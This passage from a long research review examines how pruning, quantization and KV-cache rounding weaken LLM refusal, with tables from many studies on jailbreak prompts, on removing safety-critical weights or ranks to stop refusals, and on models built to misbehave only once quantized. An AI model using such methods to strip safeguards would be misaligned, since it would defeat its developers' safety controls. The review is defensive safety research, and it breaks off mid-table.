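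The projector had the largest effect, with a score of 0.461. The attention layers of blocks 13 and 14 were next, at about 0.44, and most of the other high scores were in blocks 15 to 19. A second test estimated the probability of refusal words at each stage of processing. It rose from 0.05 percent at block 12 to 1.4 percent at block 16 and 19.6 percent by block 37 for harmful inputs, but stayed below 2.5 percent for harmless ones.

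If refusal depended mainly on the highest-scoring components, pruning them should have done more damage than pruning others. The researchers took the top 30 of the model's 81 components and pruned only those to 50 percent sparsity. For comparison, they did the same to ten random sets of 30:

| Components pruned to 50% sparsity | Genuine refusals | Incoherent refusals | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
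| Top 30 | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| Random sets of 30 (average) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Pruning the top 30 components did no more harm than pruning 30 at random. Pruning the other 51 did more harm, but the comparison isn't fair because more components lost weights. Pruning the projector alone caused a drop of about 3 points, although it had the highest patching score. Evidently, a component can strongly influence refusal and still work well with half its weights removed.

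This counts against the idea that refusal depends on a few whole layers, but it doesn't rule out a small set of critical weights within them. Each attention or MLP layer in a model of this size has more than 100 million weights, and Wanda kept the highest-scoring half, which may have included the critical ones. Random sets drawn from all 81 components would also contain about 11 of the top 30 on average, which makes a difference between the two harder to detect. Elluru and colleagues conclude that safety is "neither fully localized nor fully diffuse". In their account, refusal depends on a pathway spread across the middle layers, which tolerates selective damage but weakens when pruning affects the whole model.

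### Skipping layers in the image encoder

*Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) shows that a vision-language model can refuse less even when its language model keeps every weight. The researchers tested models that skip the later layers of their image encoder. Developers use these early exits to save computing time. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers, and the language model normally receives the output of the 23rd. The researchers passed on the output of an earlier layer instead and skipped the layers after it.

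Researchers paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5 refused a typical request when it used the normal layer, but often gave a fluent, harmful answer when it used an earlier one. LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision showed the same weakness.

The paper attributes the weaker refusal to unfamiliar input. During training, the language model had only received output from the encoder's normal layer, and its training to refuse doesn't carry over reliably to output from other layers. The study therefore supports the claim that leaving out layers can weaken refusal, but not the claim that it does so by deleting the weights that filter harmful content. The university's news report, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), could suggest that the skipped layers contained the model's safety training, because it quotes the senior researcher, Amit Roy-Chowdhury,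 as calling some of them "essential for preventing unsafe outputs".

To address this, the researchers retrained the language model on those unfamiliar inputs. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change a model. They fed the language model the output of an earlier encoder layer and rewarded it for safe answers, while keeping the encoder and projector fixed. PPO's mathematical guarantee of improvement also holds for this version, but only for the exit layer used in training.

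The table shows averages for LLaVA-1.5 before and after this retraining. The harmful requests came from the same collection as the training examples, but the researchers had kept them out of training. The accuracy figures are for ordinary questions about pictures:

| Encoder layers used as the exit | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
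| 1–8 | 53.8% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 24.9% |
| 9–16 | 49.3% | 9.6% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| 17–24 | 48.6% | 3.5% | 74.1% | 73.3% |

The retraining worked well on these requests and hardly affected accuracy. It worked less well on two sets of requests from a different collection, where average harmful compliance fell from about 65 to 38 percent and from 63 to 42 percent. Bernstein's statement that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions is therefore too strong. Some of the new refusals also look more like confusion, because the retrained model answered some requests at the earlier exits with an apology and said it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

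Exiting early also makes the model less accurate on ordinary questions. A model that exits at one of the first eight layers answers only about a quarter of them correctly, so few people would want to use it. The last group of exits is more realistic, but its average includes the layer that the model normally uses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping a few layers.

### Pruning and stereotyped answers

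Besides refusing some requests, a model should hold back when the available information can't settle a question. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave pruned models 12,148 multiple-choice questions about people of different ages, genders, ethnicities, religions and incomes. The text never contained enough information to choose a person, so the right answer was always "unknown". They recorded how often the models chose the stereotyped answer instead. Random guessing among the three options would produce the stereotyped answer 33.3 percent of the time.

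They tested three models with random, magnitude and Wanda pruning at four levels and ran every question five times. The results for Wanda:

| Model | Stereotyped answers: original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Perplexity: original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
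| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |

At 50 percent sparsity, Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5 percent, which few people would notice, but its stereotyped answers nearly doubled to well above the level of chance. The other two models' perplexity rose by 47 and 28 percent at the same sparsity, while their stereotyped answers hardly changed.

Rath and Maliakkal emphasize that at 70 percent sparsity, the models gave a stereotyped answer at least once in five runs to between 47 and 59 percent of the questions that the original models had never answered that way. Much of this may be guessing. A model that picked one of the three answers at random each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent, of the questions. Gemma's 33.2 percent is almost exactly chance, and it also chose "unknown" about a third of the time. At that sparsity,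 Gemma seems to have lost its ability to answer the questions, which is comparable to losing coherence when writing text.

Random pruning did far more damage. At 30 percent sparsity, it raised Mistral's perplexity above 41,000, and the model could no longer produce language. Random pruning is therefore of limited use for testing whether refusal is diffuse or concentrated. It destroys a real model's general ability long before sparsity reaches the 40 percent threshold in the earlier worked example, so any loss of refusal has to show up at much lower sparsity.

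Rath and Maliakkal also confirmed on an Apple computer that unstructured pruning saves no storage or time. The risk therefore matters more for kinds of pruning that do save storage or time on ordinary hardware.

### When pruning makes models refuse more

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that light pruning made some models refuse more often. They wrote 225 harmful requests and placed each inside ten jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, for example by asking it to play a character. They gave the 2,250 prompts to three models with 7 billion weights each: Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2.

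The researchers used Wanda to prune the models' attention layers to 10, 20 and 30 percent sparsity. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna refused more often as sparsity increased, up to 20 percent. The refusal rate of Llama 2 Chat, which had the most safety training, rose the most, by an average of 8.5 percent across five categories of request. Mistral's refusal rate, which was the lowest before pruning, hardly changed.

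Lost coherence can't easily explain the increase. Hasan and colleagues trained a language model to sort the answers into refusals, incomplete or irrelevant attempts, and correct answers. They counted the incomplete attempts as successful jailbreaks, so broken answers would have made the pruned models look less safe. General ability also changed little. At 20 percent sparsity, Llama 2 Chat's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 48.3 to 47.5, and its perplexity rose from 6.94 to 7.16.

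Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning acts as regularization, meaning that it simplifies a model in a way that helps it handle unfamiliar input. Their evidence comes from several experiments:

- Pruned models concentrated their attention on fewer tokens. The words of the harmful request paid more attention to one another and less to the surrounding story, and this effect peaked at 20 percent sparsity, as refusal did.
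- The pruned Llama 2 Chat found jailbreak prompts more surprising than the original did, as measured by perplexity, although its perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed.
- In simple linear models, Wanda reduced errors on new data when the inputs were strongly correlated and the data contained little noise. The reductions were mostly small, for example from 1.48 to 1.45.

The attention result may explain why pruning would help against a distracting story. It gives no reason to expect more refusals of a plainly worded request, which has no story to ignore. It is also only a correlation, so attention and refusal could both have changed for another reason.

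Pruning only the attention layers gave more protection than pruning the MLP layers or all the layers. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in each block of Llama 2 7B, so pruning them to 20 percent sparsity removes only about 6 percent of the model's weights.

When 30 percent of the attention weights were removed, which is less than 10 percent of all weights, the benefit disappeared and Llama 2 Chat refused less often than the unpruned model. Its knowledge score was still 47.0 and its perplexity 7.26, though its score on school mathematics had fallen from 19.7 to 15.5. The best-known evidence against the argument therefore includes a case where refusal fell while most general abilities held steady.

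The improvement was much smaller on another set of requests. Llama 2 Chat already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning, and the number rose to 5,706 at 20 percent sparsity, then fell to 5,695 at 30 percent. A separate test with automatically generated jailbreaks used only ten requests per model. Four succeeded without pruning, none at 30 percent sparsity, and four at 40 percent.

Later work gives the finding some support. *Compressed but Compromised* (2025) also found that pruning 10 to 30 percent of a model's weights made it more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made it less so. To help explain this, the study examined the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that tracks whether it will refuse. Hong and colleagues linked Hasan's result to a gain in their own pruned Llama 2 Chat models, but that gain was on language tests with deliberately altered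 wording and didn't appear in every model.

Elluru and colleagues found no such benefit. Genuine refusals fell slightly at both 10 and 20 percent sparsity. Their experiment differed in that they pruned a vision-language model, removed a larger share of its weights and used mostly direct requests and pictures instead of elaborate jailbreaks. Light pruning may therefore help a well-trained model refuse disguised harmful requests but have no effect on how often it refuses open ones, or slightly reduce it. To test this, researchers would need to give the same pruned models the same harmful requests with and without a disguise.

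## Does storing weights at lower precision make models refuse less?

Quantization can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests while its answers to ordinary questions score about as well as before. But many 4-bit models refuse about as often as the originals, and researchers have found few large changes at 5 bits or more.

Quantization keeps every neuron and leaves most weights close to their original values. Unlike pruning, it therefore tests whether small errors in nearly every weight are enough to weaken refusal. In the earlier worked example, errors mostly cancelled out when their directions were random but added up when they shared a direction.

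On ordinary text, compression errors look close to random. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When a model's two most likely next tokens were close in probability, the alteration hurt the leading token in a median of 50.4 percent of cases. The texts were mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia articles, so the result may not hold for harmful requests. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, cites work by Kaya that traced changes in refusal at 4 bits to the specific rounding errors. If that is right, two sets of errors of the same size could affect refusal differently.

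### How answers can change while the average stays the same

Small errors can change many individual answers without changing a model's average score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared 16-bit models with copies made using six quantization schemes. Across seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes the researchers call flips.

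This balance is surprising because a multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one, so random errors should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Dutta and colleagues explain it with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B Chat on a broad knowledge test, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small error is more likely to swap two options that are nearly tied, so wrong answers change more often. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 5.0 percent of this model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

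Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would lose 5 percent of those, or 30 right answers. About 53 of its 400 wrong answers would change, and if 40 percent of those became correct, it would gain 21. Accuracy would fall only from 60.0 to 59.1 percent, although 51 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Changes to individual answers can also cancel out in the refusal rate. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and quantization turns ten refusals into compliance and ten cases of compliance into refusals, the refusal rate is still 80 percent. But the model now helps with ten requests it used to refuse. If a model refuses 98 of 100 requests, at most two new refusals can offset the ones it loses, so its refusal rate will stay high only if it refuses by wide margins.

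Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in social bias. They made five quantized copies of each of ten models and collected 5.1 million answers on 13 sets of questions. On one set, 21 percent of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. Answers flipped 10 to 20 percent of the time when the original model was very uncertain, while confident answers flipped less than 2 percent of the time on most sets. Bias also worsened by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1 percent for others, differences that were not visible in the averages.

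### Lost refusals behind steady quality scores

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that quantization can weaken refusal without obvious damage. It examines whether a developer could check the general quality of a quantized model's answers and skip the safety tests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. These included GGUF files at up to seven levels of precision, along with five AWQ and six GPTQ copies that used 4-bit whole numbers (INT4).

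Kadadekar measured quality mainly by comparing each model's answers with reference answers. One score, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare meanings, so an answer can score well without repeating the reference word for word. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points, or improved, while refusal fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition. A tenth was a near case, because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points:

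| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
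| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers, meaning they lost safety but would have passed a quality check. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model whose AWQ and GPTQ copies avoided both kinds of failure.

The refusal losses are all whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each combination was tested on 220 prompts. If so, the smallest of the nine losses was 27 prompts and the largest was 150. Random flips between refusing and complying can't easily explain losses this large.

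GGUF files did much better at most levels. The table below shows the largest change in the refusal rate for each format, in either direction, as measured by an AI judge. Rejected copies are those that failed Kadadekar's full set of checks:

| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers, including the near case | Rejected | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
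| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ are nominally 4-bit formats, but the largest change was under 3 points for Q4_K_M and over 50 for the other two. Part of the gap may come from differences in actual precision, since the Q4_K_M file that Kurt measured averages about 4.9 bits per weight.

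Software may also have contributed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and made the other copies with different programs. Chat models are trained on prompts in a particular format, and using a different format can weaken refusal by itself. For Llama 3.2 1B, two different methods raised BERTScore by almost the same amount, about 8 points, and rounding weights rarely improves a model that much. This gives some reason to suspect a shared cause in the software.

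Kadadekar measured refusal in more than one way, which is why the AI judge's largest changes for AWQ and GPTQ are smaller than the largest losses in the first table. A search for refusal phrases and the AI judge sometimes disagreed, by as much as 65 points for Mistral 7B in the Q4_K_M format. To check the judge, Kadadekar had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9 percent, and all ten dangerous combinations kept their classification. No people checked the labels, so both judges could still make the same mistake, such as counting harmful instructions with a disclaimer as a refusal.

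Phi-2 is weaker evidence than the other models because Microsoft released it without training it on human preferences. Its GPTQ copy does refuse less, but this may not reflect damage to safety training.

Kadadekar also compared quality and safety scores in 36 pairings across six models. In every pairing, the two scores rose and fell together in at least one model and moved in opposite directions in at least one other. We would expect this if the scores were unrelated, because all six models would then show the same direction of relationship by chance only about 3 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The result shows that quality is a poor guide to safety, but not that better quality comes at the expense of safety.

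### Looking inside the quantized models

Kadadekar then looked inside the AWQ and GPTQ copies for changes that might explain the lost refusals, starting with the refusal direction, the activation pattern that tracks refusal. Kadadekar compared each copy's refusal direction with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every copy, so the direction had turned by no more than about 14 degrees. It had not turned noticeably further in the dangerous copies than in the others.

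The pattern that accompanies refusal therefore remained even in models that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. But cosine similarity does not measure how strongly a request pushes the activations. A harmful request might still push them in the right direction, but not far enough to produce a refusal. Kadadekar suggests measuring this strength in future work.

In a second test, Kadadekar gave the original models harmful and harmless prompts and picked out the 5 percent of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between the two. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these safety-associated neurons as in the rest, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

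This is weaker evidence than it first seems that compression damages safety more than other abilities. The extra error was about as large in copies that still refused as in copies that didn't, so it can't explain why some failed. A large difference in activation also doesn't prove that a neuron helps cause refusal, because it may only reflect the topic of the prompt. The later discussion of causes covers why rounding might erase safety training in particular.

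Two further tests measured how uncertain the models were about the first word of an answer and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Neither test distinguished the dangerous copies from the others.

### A warning sign in the wording of refusals

The wording of the remaining refusals was more informative. Safety-trained models often begin refusals with the same few words. As the refusal rate fell, the models used their most common opening less often, their openings became more varied, and their refusals grew longer. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by about 68 tokens.

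Kadadekar combined four such changes into a Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI):

RTSI = Σ wᵢ × φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the size of each change, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is a weight based on how closely that change tracked lost refusals. The four changes concern the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, the overall variety of openings and the average length. A higher index means that the refusals differ more from the original model's.

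With a cutoff of 0.10, the index classed 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for full safety testing. All ten dangerous copies were among those 22. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out one copy at a time, recalculated the index's weights from the other 44, and scored the missing copy.

This check is weaker than a test on new models, because Kadadekar chose the four features and the cutoff using all the copies. The index was also only slightly better than simpler measures. Changes in the share of unique openings alone identified nine of the ten dangerous copies, and changes in the refusal rate identified eight. A developer would still have to run harmful requests through every copy to calculate the index, and could simply count the refusals in those responses. Kadadekar presents the index as a way to decide which copies need closer testing, not as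 proof that the others are safe.

### Two small Qwen models

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested whether quantization affects some abilities more than others. They gave Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, 300 prompts from each of four collections. One measured instruction-following, one contained ordinary requests from real users, one asked for help with deception and one contained unsafe requests. Another language model judged the answers:

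| Version | Followed instructions | Handled ordinary requests | Complied with deceptive requests | Fulfilled unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 83.33% | 66.00% | 42.67% | 14.67% |
| INT8 | 80.33% | 62.67% | 47.00% | 13.33% |
| AWQ | 77.67% | 62.33% | 45.33% | 11.00% |
| INT4 | 82.33% | 57.67% | 53.67% | 19.00% |

The INT4 version complied with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often than the original, while its instruction-following score hardly changed. It also handled ordinary requests less well.

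The increase in unsafe fulfilment, from 14.67 to 19.00 percent, is only 13 more answers out of 300. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 4.33-point increase could easily be due to chance. The increase in deception is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals. They suggest that deceptive requests are more sensitive to quantization because many are morally ambiguous, while the unsafe requests are more obviously wrong. This would fit the idea that borderline refusals fail first.

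The AWQ version fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original, which again shows that two 4-bit versions of a model can differ.

Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model in the same family, did much worse at INT4. The share of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose from 56.67 to 77.56 percent, but the share of answers that were highly repetitive also rose, from 3.11 to 42 percent. These shares add up to more than 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of its answers counted as both repetitive and fulfilling the request, and such answers are unlikely to help anyone do harm. Its score on programming tasks fell from 41.46 to 9.15 percent. As with heavily pruned models, much of the apparent weakening of refusal was part of a general collapse in performance.

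### Bit width

Lower precision usually does more damage, but the number in a format's name can understate the bits used per weight. Ferrara measured the actual bits per weight in files for two large models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The "3-bit" files used 4.31 and 4.01 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" files used 2.79 and 2.22. Precision also varied within each file. In the "2-bit" Qwen file, the MLP weights used 2.13 bits on average, compared with 3.55 for the attention weights. A study that groups models by label may therefore compare models with quite different amounts of compression.

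The models in Ferrara's study responded to stereotypes much as the originals did down to about 4 measured bits per weight. Their behaviour changed sharply at 2.79 bits and below. The study tested no files between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so it can't show where in that range the change begins.

Rounding the temporary data a model creates as it runs can have a similar effect. As a model writes an answer, it stores attention data about earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing it. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only this cache and left every weight at 16 bits. They then measured the share of previously refused requests that the model fulfilled.

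Refusal failed at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B, at 4 bits in Mistral-7B and only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, the share of refusals that turned into compliance rose from 0.8 percent at 3 bits to 91.8 percent at 2 bits.

Only some of these failures support the claim that refusal fails before general ability. Mistral-7B fits this claim, since it lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by just 3 percent. Qwen also lost its ability to predict ordinary text, with its perplexity rising about 1,800-fold at 6 bits. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern at 3 bits, where its perplexity rose to 31 but only 1.7 percent of its refusals turned into compliance.

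The researchers also rounded the cache one layer at a time. In Qwen, rounding only the first layer to 3 bits turned 68.8 percent of refusals into compliance. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding any one of 33 of the 48 layers affected more than 10 percent of refusals. The researchers argue that refusal fails suddenly when it is concentrated and gradually when it is spread out. But the earlier worked example, in which every request had the same margin, predicted that spread-out refusal would fail suddenly at a threshold. How suddenly refusal fails is therefore a poor test of how it is encoded.

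### Quantization method

No quantization method is consistently the safest. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, assessed 66 quantized variants, made with four methods that compress a finished model and two that train it further so that its weights can adapt to lower precision. They also wrote a test of 1,067 difficult safety questions and had people evaluate some of the answers.

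Both kinds of method could make models less safe, and none did best across all tests, models and levels of precision. At 4 bits, for example, the QUIK method did well on Llama 3.1 8B but poorly on Mistral 7B, while AWQ did well on Mistral but showed weaknesses on Llama. At 2 bits, Llama's safety scores fell considerably and Mistral's only slightly on a multiple-choice test. AQLM, which stores groups of weights together instead of rounding each one separately, did best at this level.

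Kharinaev and colleagues found that the methods involving further training tended to be less safe. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Every technique they tested lowered safety, but compressing a finished model lowered it more than methods involving further training did. Further training can repair rounding damage or weaken refusal, depending on what the training examples teach, so both results could be right for the models and data involved.

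Some newer methods take safety into account when deciding how to store each weight. *Q-resafe* also proposes a repair, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) proposes protecting the weights that matter most. The later discussion of safer compression considers whether such remedies work.

### Model size and the strength of safety training

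The main evidence that models don't generally refuse less at 4 bits comes from Prasad and Pal's *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026). They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Six AI judges classified about 322,000 answers.

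Quantization to 4 bits left harmful compliance unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its harmful compliance rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

This differs sharply from Kadadekar's finding that three of five AWQ copies were hidden dangers. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. One plausible explanation is that models with stronger safety training refuse by wide enough margins that the errors from 4-bit storage don't stop them from refusing.

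Lower precision may affect larger models less, partly because they tend to have wider margins, but the evidence is mixed. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually had fewer flips, although 3 to 8 percent of Llama 2 70B's answers flipped at 4 bits. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, though their largest had only 14 billion weights. In the study of KV caches, Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits while Mistral-7B lost some, but a Qwen model with 72 billion weights collapsed at 2 bits. Kadadekar tested only models with up to about 7 billion weights, so the largest losses in that study may not carry over to bigger models.

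### Choice of test

Ferrara's results show how much the choice of test matters. At 2.79 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B still refused at least 98 percent of plainly harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate was 5.7 percentage points lower at 2.22 bits than at full precision. A developer who tested only direct refusal would have found a small change in Gemma and almost none in Qwen.

Ferrara also asked the models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. The full-precision Qwen model challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6 percent of its answers. This share fell by 24.8 points at 2.79 bits and by 53.7 points at 2.27 bits. Much of the loss came from answers that merely repeated the opening, which made up 26 percent of answers at 2.79 bits and 53 percent at 2.27 bits. Among answers that continued the article, the loss at 2.79 bits was only 3 points.

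Gemma still produced text at 2.22 bits, but its share of such answers fell by 27.6 percentage points according to one AI judge and 9.8 according to another. The share of answers in which Gemma endorsed the stereotype rose from 28.2 to 45.1 percent, according to the first judge.

The two tests differ most clearly on Bonsai-27B, a related model that Prism ML made by training Qwen3.6-27B to work with weights of about one bit. Bonsai refused 98.8 percent of direct harmful requests but declined to continue only 2.9 percent of the stereotyped articles, compared with 26.1 percent for the original model. Rounding alone may not be responsible, because Bonsai also went through further training. Even so, the results show that a model can keep refusing obvious requests after losing most of its refusals in less obvious cases.

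Multiple-choice tests can miss weakened refusal. In the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, 4-bit models scored slightly higher than the originals on a multiple-choice safety test. The same test failed to distinguish the original Llama from a version deliberately altered to remove its refusal. The test evidently measured whether a model could recognize a safe answer, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

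Repeated tests of an unchanged model can also give different results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt on 5.1 percent of prompts at a temperature of 0 and 23.6 percent at a temperature of 1. Prasad and Pal found that a higher temperature made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even when the average rate at which they complied with harmful requests changed little. Researchers who compare one answer from the original model with one from the quantized copy may therefore attribute changes to quantization that would have happened without it.

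Researchers have shown that someone can deliberately prepare a model to behave safely at full precision and misbehave once quantized, so testing only the original model is not enough either.

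## How few weights can refusal be traced to?

Researchers have made chat models stop refusing most harmful requests by disabling about 3 percent of their weights, and sometimes less than 1 percent, with a modest loss of general ability. These results are the main support for the argument that refusal is concentrated in a small share of the weights. But 3 percent of a model with 7 billion weights is still 210 million weights, and different methods and test data identify different weights.

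### Comparing two rankings of the weights

The best-known estimate comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, in which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model must understand the request, recognize that it is harmful and write a suitable reply, so many of the weights that support refusal also support the model's other abilities. The researchers wanted to find the weights that matter for refusal alone.

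The researchers used one set of harmful requests paired with refusals and another of ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. For each set, they ranked the model's weights by their estimated contribution to its answers. They then looked for weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They call these "safety-critical neurons", but each one is a single weight.

When Wei and colleagues removed a selected set of weights, less than 3 percent of the total, harmful compliance on 100 requests rose from 0 to over 90 percent. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent for the original model. Three of the tests offer two options per question and three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5 percent. A fall from 58 to 50 percent would erase about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues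 counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the answers counted as harmful may have been useless.

A second analysis gives better evidence that refusal can fail without the model losing its general ability. We can write any weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. The paper calls them "ranks", and a typical matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 of them. Removing about 2.5 percent of the ranks, chosen because they mattered for refusal and not for ordinary answers, greatly increased harmful compliance. In one case, harmful compliance reached 71 percent while accuracy stayed at 58 percent.

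Each rank contributes to every weight in its matrix, so removing one slightly changes them all, nearly 17 million in an attention matrix of this model. Refusal can therefore look concentrated when measured in ranks but spread out when measured in weights.

### Overlap with general ability

The weights that mattered most for refusal were also vital for general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the top-ranked weights for refusal, including those also needed for ordinary answers, Llama 2 7B Chat stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35 percent, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important rank had a similar effect, with accuracy falling to 38 percent. The 3 percent figure therefore covers only the part of refusal that the researchers could separate from general ability.

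Removing the weights least relevant to refusal made the model slightly more resistant to some jailbreaks, which fits Hasan and colleagues' finding that light pruning can increase refusal. Removing weights at random did much more damage, and accuracy fell below 50 percent after 10 percent of them were removed.

The researchers also tested whether they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of a single attention head. They could do this with over 95 percent accuracy for more than half of the model's 1,024 heads. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the most informative heads weakened refusal less than removing the weights found by comparing the two rankings. Many parts of the model evidently contain information about whether a request is harmful, including some that refusal doesn't depend on.

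Further training on harmless examples can also make a model refuse less. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing the weights that ranked highest for refusal, so that training couldn't change them. The table shows harmful compliance after two amounts of training:

| Share of weights frozen | Brief training | Ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 94% |
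| 29% | 38% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped after brief training, but only when it covered far more than 3 percent of them. After longer training, freezing even two-thirds made little difference. The researchers suggest that training creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Compressing a finished model doesn't normally involve such training, so the result doesn't apply directly to compression, but it does show that changes to other weights can stop a model from refusing even when its most safety-relevant weights are intact.

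### Whole neurons instead of single weights

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for larger units. They defined a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix, which contains thousands of weights. For each harmful request, they measured how much a layer's output would change without each neuron, and they kept the neurons that mattered for every request. They then switched off these neurons, about 0.5 percent of the total, and compared the result with switching off the same number at random:

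| Model | Harmful compliance: original | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | General ability: original | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
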